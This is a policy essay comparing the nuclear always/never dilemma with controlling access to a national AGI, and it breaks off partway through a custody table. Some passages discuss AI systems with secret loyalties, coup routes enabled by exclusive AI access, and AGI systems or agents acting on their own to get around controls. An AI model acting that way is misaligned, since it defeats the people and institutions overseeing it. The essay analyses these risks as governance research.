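# The Always/Never Dilemma of Nuclear Command as a Template for Controlling Access to AGI

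## What the always/never requirement is and why it is hard to meet

The always/never dilemma is the conflict between two demands that governments make of their nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when someone entitled to order their use does so, and they must never go off for any other reason. The American political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma, and much later writing on nuclear command and control (the people, rules and equipment through which a state manages its arsenal and would order its use) starts from it. A step that serves one demand often harms the other. For example, a missile that its crew can fire within a minute is easier to fire by mistake, and a warhead with many locks may stay locked when the president orders its use.

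An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks. A government that owned or directed an AGI would want it always to respond to the people entitled to direct it, including in an emergency, and never to anyone else. This looks much like the nuclear problem, though whether the nuclear remedies would work for AGI is a separate question.

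Custody is physical possession of a weapon, or of an AI model and the machines that run it. Use authority is the recognized right to order the use of the weapon or AI system. Custody of an AI model depends largely on who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

The people who hold nuclear weapons often lack the authority to use them. In *Pressing the Button*, an article based on their study of the nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the legal or political authority to use the weapons from the physical ability to do so. They find that in most if not all of these states, the authority is held at a much higher level than the ability. For example, a submarine captain may have missiles on board that only the president, who is nowhere near them, has the right to launch.

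### Two ways to fail

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) bases the always requirement on deterrence. If an adversary believed that a massive or clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong incentive to strike early in any crisis. The president therefore needs a working option even after a devastating attack and with very little time. The never requirement exists because a single detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

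Engineers work to the same pair of demands. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the safety, security and control of weapons, says that a weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and must not detonate in any other setting or for any other reason. A footnote adds that insiders call this the always/never rule. Some writers, including Narang (2019) in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, call the always side "positive control" and the never side "negative control". But the department uses "positive control" to mean a secure hold on a weapon at all times, which is closer to the never side, so "always side" and "never side" are the safer terms.

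The "always" demand limits the share of valid orders on which the system fails to act, and the "never" demand limits how often it acts without a valid order. Either error rate is easy to bring to zero if the other does not matter, so the difficulty lies entirely in keeping both low in one system. A dismantled arsenal will never go off without authority, but it will also fail on every valid order. A bomb wired to explode at any alarm would hardly ever miss a valid order, but would explode intolerably often without one.

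The rates are also hard to weigh against each other because they come in different units. Failure to act is measured as a fraction of orders, and orders are so rare that there is almost no data. Wrongful action is a continuous risk, measured per year or per weapon. The Department of Defense sets its accident limits in the second way. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a plane crash, lightning strike, fire or other abnormal event, the limit is one in a million per event. For deliberate misuse by a person, the department describes locks, rules and personnel screening but gives no probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one.

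That last gap matters because the second error has several causes. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, divides unwanted use into accidental use, which comes from mishandling or poor design, and unauthorized use, in which the people holding the weapons fire them without political approval. A commander might deliberately bypass the chain of command, or a loyal commander might fire without asking because the enemy is about to capture the position. Screening for loyalty might catch the first commander but not the second. On the always side, the main danger he identifies is decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces, so that no order arrives.

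### Why a fix for one side often costs the other

The number of steps needed to use a nuclear weapon affects both how quickly a state can respond to an attack and how easily someone can launch without permission. In Arceneaux's example, a state that fears a surprise attack can store its warheads assembled and ready, which shortens its response time but also removes several of the steps that stand between a rogue or confused officer and a launch. A state that fears its own officers can store the parts separately. This slows both authorized and unauthorized launches, and an enemy who strikes first may destroy the parts before anyone assembles them.

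The choice of explosive is a smaller example of this trade-off. Nuclear weapons contain conventional explosive, and designers can choose a type so insensitive that a fire or a blow is very unlikely to set it off. But this type is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and the Department of Defense notes that some weapons cannot use it and still meet their operational requirements. Feaver's own example for the Senate was predelegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. This can defeat an enemy's plan for a disarming first strike, but it also gives more people the power to launch.

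Each of these measures works the same way whether or not an order is valid. Extra steps slow both lawful and unlawful crews. A measure that could distinguish between them would avoid much of the trade-off, and better technology has helped with this.

The clearest example is inside the warhead, where designers put the components needed for detonation behind a barrier against stray electrical energy. The gateways through the barrier are switches called stronglinks, each of which opens only to one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses that lightning or static electricity is very unlikely to produce. Modern American designs call for two independent stronglinks. A person must enter the pattern for the first, and the weapon does not store it. The pattern for the second often comes from sensors that detect the expected flight path. This adds little difficulty for a crew with a valid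 order, though a wrong pattern will lock the switch.

Weaklinks, by contrast, are parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate. Designers make them fail early in a fire or crash, before the stronglinks or the barrier give way. A weaklink makes the weapon less reliable, but only in conditions such as an aircraft fire, where the "always" and "never" requirements do not conflict because the military does not expect full reliability.

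Some improvements reduce both errors at once. If communications between the president and the forces can survive an attack, a valid order is more likely to get through, and there is less reason to delegate launch authority in advance. More time to decide has a similar effect, and Feaver counts investments that provide it in a crisis among the wisest available. He mentions missile defenses and better links between the president and his advisers. He told the senators that earlier generations had found ways to improve the system without making the dilemma worse. The right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world, and he described it as something to manage continuously.

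He was also wary of relying on hardware alone, because equipment depends on the rules for using it, and those rules depend on people. Reviews of the American system found faulty equipment less often than they found rules with unintended effects, or staff who had quietly worked around a cumbersome procedure. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions on subordinates, even to the point where they cannot do their jobs, give them a stronger incentive to invent shortcuts that their superiors do not know about or do not understand. A safeguard can therefore seem excellent as designed but leave the real error rate unchanged, or even raise it.

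### Civilian control as a third demand

The always/never requirement does not specify who may give the order. If a general had full legal power to launch, an arsenal could respond to every valid order and no invalid one, yet elected leaders would have no say in its use. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, therefore describe a trilemma, whose third element is that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than they control conventional forces.

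The requirement is hard to meet partly because soldiers and politicians can both act in good faith and still want different things in the same crisis. An officer whose missiles are under threat may feel pressure to use them before he loses them. A civilian leader might accept the loss of those missiles, and of the troops around them, to keep the war from growing.

Civilian control makes the always side harder to meet because the fewer people who can release the weapons, the fewer an enemy has to kill or cut off. It can also weaken the never side, which is less obvious because tight civilian control looks like one more safeguard. Under Feaver's paradox of control, officers who find the rules unworkable will look for ways around them. Narang describes how a government that keeps weapons away from its soldiers in peacetime leaves them with little practice in handling them. If war approaches,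 it may have to hand the weapons over to soldiers who are under extreme stress and doing unfamiliar work. Feaver and Geers judge that predelegation favors the always side but weakens both the never side and civilian control.

None of the three demands protects against a reckless order from a lawful civilian leader, because such an order is valid and a system that carried it out would be working as intended.

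### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver's work distinguishes two broad ways of managing these conflicts. Arceneaux and Feaver (2023), in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, call a system assertive when political leaders keep both the decision to use nuclear weapons and physical control of them, and delegative when lower commanders have the weapons and the freedom to decide. Assertive control favors the never side but risks paralysis, while delegative control favors the always side but depends heavily on officers' professionalism.

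China and Britain both have working systems of nuclear command, but the two differ greatly. China has historically stored its warheads apart from its missiles, with a political commissar overseeing the stores, and releases warheads to the missile units only when the top military commission and Politburo leaders direct it. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine and tells the commander what to do if contact with the political leadership is permanently lost. The navy has complete physical control of the missiles on patrol, and no technical lock prevents the crew from firing them.

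Several pressures should, in theory, push a state toward either delegation or central control. Short warning time and fear of decapitation favor delegation, and both are worst for a country with a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy. A neighbor with a much stronger conventional army also favors delegation, because a state that means to deter invasion with nuclear weapons must be able to use them on the battlefield before the invader overruns the country. Armed forces with political influence will tend to ask for delegation because it gives them autonomy. Distrust of the military favors central control, since a ruler who fears a coup has strong reason to keep warheads away from potential rivals.

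The evidence for this scheme is uneven. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver began by deduction because reliable data were scarce, and much remains secret. Where Arceneaux and Feaver could check the predictions, external danger predicted the outcome less well than one might expect. Britain kept its delegative system after the Soviet threat collapsed, which they attribute to its armed forces' long involvement in nuclear decisions and perhaps to bureaucratic inertia. China stayed assertive through decades in which its arsenal was vulnerable, first to Soviet and later to American forces. Its policy of waiting to retaliate and its domestic politics fit that outcome better. Distrust is an imperfect predictor too, since France appears to have delegated despite a coup attempt that touched its nuclear arsenal. These factors influence a government's decision but do not determine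 it.

A country can also change its approach. Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes how American custody policy moved from assertive control in the 1940s to delegative control in the mid-1950s and back towards assertive control around 1960.

The two types also leave out timing. Someone in uniform must eventually be able to fire, so every state that intends to use its weapons will give up physical control at some point. Narang and Arceneaux both think the useful question is when this happens. American submarine crews in the Cold War could physically launch in peacetime, whether or not they had the authority to. Pakistan is thought to keep its weapons unassembled and under central control in quiet times. It would probably assemble and disperse them early in a crisis with India, leaving few physical restraints on the units that held them. Arceneaux calls this middle type conditional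 control. It provides good protection in ordinary times, but much of that protection is lost just as fear and confusion rise. In a later essay, Arceneaux argues that delegating this early makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

### What the record can prove

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the accidents and near misses of the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concluded that the U.S. military had been "asked to do the impossible". The passage, which the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, lists the demands. The military had to be able to destroy a vast range of targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, and it could never have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. Sagan judged that the commands were less successful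 than people knew at the time, but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the failures to limits on how safe any organization can be, rather than to incompetence.

If always and never mean zero errors, Sagan is surely right, since no organization can promise that. If they are read as error rates, meeting them is a matter of degree, and a more hopeful view is possible. Reif (2017), in *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, reports that all three witnesses at the hearing where Feaver spoke described existing layers of safeguards and reviews and urged Congress to be careful about changing them. In the 1990s debate over whether more countries could safely hold nuclear weapons, the two sides were largely arguing over the same history. Optimists expected new nuclear powers to manage at least as well as the superpowers had, and pessimists replied that the superpower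 record was hardly reassuring. Feaver accepts both that the United States never had a truly catastrophic nuclear accident and that there were far too many close calls.

Eighty years without an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation is some evidence of safety, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much. Suppose the chance of such a detonation is the same each year, *p*, and the years are independent. The chance of eighty clean years is then (1 − *p*)^80. If *p* is 1 percent, this is about 45 percent, so a system that dangerous would have close to an even chance of producing the record we have. The chance falls to one in twenty when *p* is about 3.7 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 or 10 percent, but weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent, which few people would knowingly accept.

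Experience is even less able to confirm the engineering limits. If ten thousand weapons had each served a full lifetime without a nuclear accident, the same reasoning would show only that the risk was probably below three in ten thousand per lifetime, which is about 300,000 times looser than one in a billion. Confidence in the official figure has to come from testing components and analyzing how they fail. Close calls help because they show which barriers failed and which one held. But the same close call can be read as evidence of safety because one barrier held, or of danger because the others failed, and more data will not remove that ambiguity.

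There is hardly any record of whether the always requirement has been met. Feaver and Geers observe that, apart from the two bombs of 1945, the American military has prepared for nuclear war but never fought one. Exercises can test parts of the system, but nobody can fully test whether the whole would work after a nuclear attack until one happens, as Narang points out about states that plan to delegate late. Successful deterrence doesn't show that the system would work either, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. Throughout the Cold War, the American arsenal could have been quite likely to fail in a retaliatory strike, and the history would have been the same as long as Soviet planners did not know.

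## What it would mean to direct a national AGI system

### Where things stand in December 2026

The American government has announced no AGI project of its own, and the strongest AI models come from companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) lists the latest releases: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, Hydrogen and Neon from Google, and Qwen4 Max from the Chinese firm Alibaba. None comes from a government laboratory, though the list would not include a secret project, American or foreign.

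The nearest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy, in *The Genesis Mission* (2025), describes it as a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and partly in access to their models. The government is therefore at least partly a customer for the models it uses. A government can also set up a body to make AGI policy without having an AGI system to direct. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, reported that the defense bill then close to passage in Congress would create a steering committee of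 senior national security officials for that purpose.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is weak evidence of how capable the models are, because an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

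Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that these controls work, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports. The promises are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

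Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Force's job is to coordinate and to write a report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the risks it will study, from banking to the water supply, and adds that the reported charter raises the idea of legally requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the Force began work in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents. With a 120-day deadline, its report should arrive in February 2027.

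In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a way to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases that involve AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by January 31.

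None of this settles who may give a model instructions, change it or copy it. In the text reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended", but the four promises don't specify whose intentions count. Suppose a chief executive had his engineers retrain a model to favor his own interests. The model would behave as he intended, and an auditor who tested it only for hacking and weapons dangers could pass it. A duty to report breaches would address access more directly, since theft of the weights is a breach, but the report would come after the theft.

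### The acts that count as direction

A president deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon can order its use, choose its target, or hold it back, but has little else to decide at that moment. Someone in charge of an AGI would have more powers, and each can go wrong in both of the ways the always/never dilemma describes.

| Act | What "always" would demand | What "never" would demand |
|---|---|---|
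| Giving the system a task | It carries out a lawful task from an entitled person, even during an attack or a network failure | No outsider can give it tasks, and no insider can use it for ends outside his or her office |
| Widening its permissions, so that it can use more tools, accounts, money or machines | Officials can open extra permissions fast enough to help in an emergency | Nobody can open them alone or in secret, and the system cannot open them for itself |
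| Retraining it | Engineers can repair a dangerous fault, or a habit of refusing lawful tasks | Nobody can remove its limits or change whom it serves without others knowing |
| Copying the weights | A working copy survives if an enemy destroys a data center | No copy reaches a machine outside the approved ones |
| Granting others access | Successors, deputies and overseers get access when they have a right to it | Nobody can let in people without that right, or shut out people who have it |
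| Stopping the system | It halts when an entitled person orders it to | No enemy or rival faction can switch it off |

The two columns conflict more in some rows than in others. Retraining is seldom urgent. If a review by several people takes a week, the government loses a week of improvement and usually nothing worse, so a strict rule barely compromises the always requirement. Emergency permissions are much harder. An AGI might be able to repair the damage from a cyberattack on the power grid, but only if it could enter the utilities' control systems. Officials could grant that access in advance, which would allow a fast response but create a standing danger of misuse, or they could wait and have to assemble the right people in the middle of a blackout.

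Copying the system's weights creates a similar conflict. A single set in one guarded building is easy to watch but also easy to bomb. Each backup makes the system more likely to survive an attack, but it also adds a place where the weights could be stolen.

The last row has no close match in the nuclear case. An unused bomb is safe to leave alone, so a failure to act violates only the "always" requirement. An AGI would normally be running, and the most important order it must always obey might be the order to stop.

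These powers also overlap. Someone who can run a copy of the weights has all the other powers over that copy, free of the rules that govern the original. An official who can retrain the system can remove the limits on the tasks it accepts. A government that carefully controlled who could give the system tasks, but only loosely controlled who could copy or retrain it, would have little control over the system. Unauthorized copying is also harder to undo than most other errors, because nobody can be sure they have found every further copy the thief made.

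### The case for a government chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that only a government can exercise this kind of control properly. He reasoned that AI much smarter than people would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a company's chief executive should not have sole command of it, since democracies have decided that elected governments should command such weapons. He thought it quite plausible that a chief executive with such a system could overthrow the American government without his employees' help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also thought AI companies had so little internal control at the time that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing.

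His positive case is that courts, elections, legislatures and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained American governments for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and the country does not guard against this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. He also argues that no private company is likely to keep China from getting its model weights without help from the intelligence agencies and physical protection for its data centers.

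The project he has in mind could be a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, or the companies could become contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so it need not involve nationalization. He notes that this differs from nuclear practice in an important way, because private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He also wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials, because the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was kept secret even from the vice president.

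He expected such a project by 2027 or 2028. That could still happen, though so far Washington has preferred what Trump calls self-policing. Some calls for public control come from people with concerns other than China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and he fears leaving it with oligarchs.

Aschenbrenner makes a good case against leaving the final decision to one executive, but says much less about the alternative. He asks how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and remarks that hardly anyone has tried to find out. His evidence, the long record of American institutions, also comes from a world in which people had to carry out every order. It is weaker evidence about the future if obedient machines replace the generals who might refuse.

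### Exclusive access as a route to power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss that worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They name three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, whereas a human workforce has many loyalties. AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning they are disposed to serve a particular person or group against the systems' stated purpose. A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI with the abilities needed for a coup.

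The danger from openly or secretly loyal systems depends on ministries and armies using them. Exclusive access can become dangerous earlier, while the system is still inside the project that built it.

The report supposes an AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that if AI came to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock and might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

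Several pressures would then concentrate control of this workforce. Only a few organizations build frontier models, and rising costs or a government merger could reduce the number. Once AI does AI research better than people can, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Inside that project, a chief executive or senior official could ask to restrict the newest system to a few people. They would have respectable reasons, such as security, since fewer users means fewer leaks.

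The report then describes several routes to a coup. The group could have its AI develop autonomous weapons quickly, without human engineers who might raise the alarm. It could hack the autonomous systems the armed forces already use. It would not need to capture the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. A less violent group could use the system to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and look for weak points in the constitution. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. A head of state could ask the system how to get loyal AI into the army, and a chief executive could use it to plant secret loyalties that outsiders lack the skill to find.

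How convincing this is depends largely on how far ahead the leading group is. If several groups had systems of similar strength, each group's plans would meet equally capable opposition, and the banks, ministries and armies under attack could defend themselves with comparable tools. Forethought accepts that a single leading project makes the danger much greater, but sees a serious risk even with several. It is also uncertain whether a group could carry out its plans by force. Designing a weapon is quicker than building it, and a group that wants no human accomplices needs robots or automated factories, or military systems it can hijack. The report assumes AI well beyond that of early 2025. In late 2026 Mowshowitz thought AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that it might not.

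In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree with Aschenbrenner that a chief executive with such a system could carry out a coup. But Aschenbrenner expects public institutions to restrain the people at the top of a government project, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. They advise governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Theft by a foreign power could be such a risk, so someone who accepted both arguments might still support a central project but put much more effort into its internal checks.

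The never side of the always/never requirement then covers two dangers, unauthorized access and access concentrated in too few people. Nuclear safeguards mostly narrow access, because every additional person who can arm a weapon is an additional danger. Narrowing access to an AGI also keeps out thieves and saboteurs, but it creates the small privileged circle that the report warns about. The report therefore recommends that AI companies protect their systems with security that holds even against senior executives, and that they share the systems' capabilities with several independent parties.

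The two recommendations are compatible if custody of the weights stays separate from the authority to use the system. Courts, legislators and rival agencies could all have the right to use the system through a controlled connection that records what they ask, while the weights remain in a few guarded places. Shared use would give the other branches of government comparable help in spotting and resisting a plot, but it would not reveal a plotter who had a private copy.

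### How an AGI differs from a bomb

Nuclear weapons are kept for deterrence and almost never detonated, while a national AGI would be in constant use, mostly for harmless tasks. Crews can give a nuclear order their full attention because real ones almost never come. But suppose an AGI receives 100 million instructions a day, and one in a million is improper. A screen that catches 99 percent of the improper instructions would still let about one through every day. If it also wrongly blocked one proper instruction in a thousand, it would stop about 100,000 of them a day. Only about one blocked instruction in a thousand would be actual misuse, and human reviewers would soon stop expecting to find any.

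One advantage of continuous use is that an AGI in daily service, unlike the American arsenal, would provide plenty of evidence about how reliably it carries out ordinary tasks, though very little about how it would perform if it lost half its data centers.

A second set of difficulties arises because the system is software. A count of the stockpile will show that a bomb is missing, but a thief can copy the system's weights and leave the original in place. Aschenbrenner treats such a theft as handing the enemy the finished product, which is right if the thief can run the system.

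Harm can also build up through tasks that look ordinary. An official planning to stay in office illegally might ask for a study of emergency powers, a comparison of army officers' careers, a set of speeches and a list of flaws in military software. A loyal official could ask for all of these in good faith. A warhead's stronglink can distinguish an arming signal from lightning, but an improper instruction to an AGI may have the same wording as a proper one and differ only in the purpose of the person who gives it. Checking identity doesn't stop an authorized user with a bad purpose.

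Finally, an AGI system could act on its own to get around its controls, whereas a warhead can only go off by accident. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, already do things that nobody asked them to do. Crowell & Moring cite recent cyber breaches involving agents as one reason for growing concern about safety, and the signatories of the Accord specifically promise to keep their models from hacking. The never requirement could fail even if a government identified every user perfectly and nobody gave an improper order. The Accord is mainly about this kind of failure, while Aschenbrenner's chain of command and the concerns about exclusive access in the Forethought report are mainly about the people who give the orders. Progress on one problem may therefore not help with the other.

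### Which uses of the nuclear comparison survive

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She documents how common they have become in Washington, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024 and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Part of her objection is that the harms arise differently. A president who launches nuclear weapons directly causes deaths within about half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model causes harm only later, when some of its many users turn it to criminal or violent ends. She cites two other experts who say that nuclear history contains nothing comparable to the public release of such a general and improvable tool.

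The objection is strongest against plans for models that the public can use. A national AGI system might be used only by a few officials, and the harm could then follow from a single command, much as it does with a weapon. Defenders of the comparison can also point out that civilian uses did not make nuclear technology unmanageable. Aschenbrenner says that AI will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet, and that nuclear technology also had peaceful uses. In his main example, Boeing built bombers with the military, used what it learned to make an airliner, and today can sell airliners freely but stealth fighters only to the government.

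A state can lock up a bomber and let the company that built it sell airliners, because they are separate machines. An AGI system is harder to divide this way, because the same set of weights might design both medicines and pathogens. A company can train a public version to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who gets the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

Gibbons herself finds the comparison helpful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. That point holds, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the American nuclear system unchanged, because the president alone can decide to launch. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power, that in polls most Americans say they are uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. An AGI project that moved final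 command from a chief executive to a president on the same terms would still leave it with one person.

The comparison also fits some acts in the table better than others. Copying the weights, retraining the system and opening major new permissions are rare, serious and easy to define in advance, and most can wait a few hours or days for a second opinion. They resemble the release of a weapon in these respects, so there is good reason to expect nuclear methods to be useful for controlling them. Everyday tasks are too many and too varied for a launch procedure. Controlling them is more like detecting bank fraud, where investigators watch for patterns across millions of harmless transactions.

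The comparison gives much less support to claims about who should own AGI or how fast to build it. The Manhattan Project was a crash program to make a weapon before Germany could. One can reject it as a model for AI, as Gibbons does, and still learn from the people who later decided who would guard the weapons.

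## How custody of nuclear weapons passed from civilians to the military, 1946–1961

At the end of 1946, the American army handed over its atomic bombs to a civilian agency. Apart from short loans for exercises, for more than three years the armed forces could obtain a bomb only if the president ordered the agency to deliver it. By January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of a stockpile of some 18,000 weapons. The early arrangement is probably the closest nuclear precedent for having one body guard the weights of a national AGI system while another has the authority to use it.

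### Possession as a control on use

The army had run the Manhattan Project, and a bill that Congress considered in 1945 would have let serving officers help govern and manage the agency that replaced it. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilians. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), explains that the law made the AEC responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on military matters, including the use and storage of bombs.

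The Act let the president "from time to time" direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the law does not address the use of those weapons, although people often cite this clause as the only statutory basis for the president's authority to launch them. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes how, almost three years after Hiroshima, the government still had no official policy on who could order an atomic attack or in what circumstances. Custody filled this gap, because a bomber crew could not drop a bomb that the AEC had not released, and only the president could order its release.

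Civilian custody was more a legal barrier than a physical one. At a storage site code-named Baker, the AEC had eleven employees and the military had about 500 people, including some 200 guards, so the civilians could not have physically stopped the military from taking a bomb. But an officer who wanted one without a presidential order would have had to break the law in front of hundreds of colleagues, any of whom might have refused to help.

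### The argument of July 1948

The military began asking for custody almost at once, and the Berlin crisis made the request urgent. When the Soviet Union blockaded the city in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States. By then the military and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already tried to settle the dispute at a meeting in New Mexico. There, the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. Its chairman, Donald Carpenter, thought the military could do everything except research into better designs. He suggested that the military take the bombs and give AEC scientists access to them, but David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, refused.

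James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, took the matter to Truman on July 21. Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), record a fifteen-minute discussion in a room that was crowded partly because Lilienthal had insisted on bringing all the other commissioners.

Forrestal argued that the military should have custody of the bombs. The AEC kept them but the military had to assemble and deliver them, and he thought this division would cause confusion and delay if an enemy attacked in force. With custody, the military could also store the bombs where it was likely to need them. He believed that crews had to inspect and handle a weapon constantly to learn its possible defects, be able to alter it in an emergency and have confidence in it. Their experience would also help scientists improve the designs.

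His most general argument was for unified command, which *Meeting at the White House* (1948), Forrestal's diary entry for the day, lists as one of the two chief reasons for the request. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military's atomic weapons organization, had set out the reasoning in a memorandum after the New Mexico meeting. He wrote that authority should run in one clear line from the president to the fighting units, and that it had to include authority over their weapons. If "two masters" controlled a single function, people would be unsure who had to do what, and something essential might go undone even if neither master was careless.

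Lilienthal replied that the atomic bomb differed from other weapons because its use would have the widest international and diplomatic consequences. He argued that custody was therefore a question of national policy for the president to decide. He also pointed out that the law creating the AEC dealt with the president's constitutional powers. He added that the AEC had the necessary expertise and that leaving the bombs with it would make inspection and further development more efficient. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had already argued that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

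The military's rebuttal went badly. In Wellerstein's account, drawn from Lilienthal's diary, the air force secretary, Stuart Symington, compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after hearing customers' complaints. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said that it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, objected that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

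Truman rejected the request two days later. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., 1975) lists the reasons he gave: public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the state of the world. He told Forrestal privately that the coming election had influenced him and that they could revisit the question afterwards. But in April 1949 he told the AEC's scientific advisers that the matter would stay settled for as long as he had anything to do with it.

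The two men's underlying disagreement was over whether separate custody added anything to the president's legal authority. A week before the meeting, Truman had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. Forrestal answered that the military did not intend to limit the president's freedom. If officers always obeyed, Truman would have lost little control by giving them the bombs. Separate custody is worth having if an officer might disobey or misunderstand an order, or if the delay it causes might lead the president to reconsider a rash decision.

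The readiness argument for military custody was weaker in 1948 than it later became. The military had only two teams that could assemble bombs, and each would need an estimated 24 to 36 hours per bomb. General George Kenney, who commanded the bomber force, expected to need up to five days before a single aircraft could take off with a bomb, and up to thirty before a full group could attack. He wanted the air force to control the stockpile, but he also asked for simpler bombs and more assembly teams, which would probably have saved more time than a transfer of custody.

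By 1950 the technical arguments on both sides no longer held. About 1,500 trained military personnel were inspecting and maintaining the bombs under AEC supervision. They had become familiar with the weapons without having custody, which Forrestal had thought impossible, and were competent to look after them, which Bradbury had doubted.

### From parts to complete weapons, 1950–1953

Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons each agency held, and the last column below is calculated from their figures. The years are fiscal years, which then ended on June 30. The table evidently leaves out bombs without their nuclear parts, because the military had more than a hundred of those overseas by the autumn of 1950.

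| Year | AEC | Military | Military share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
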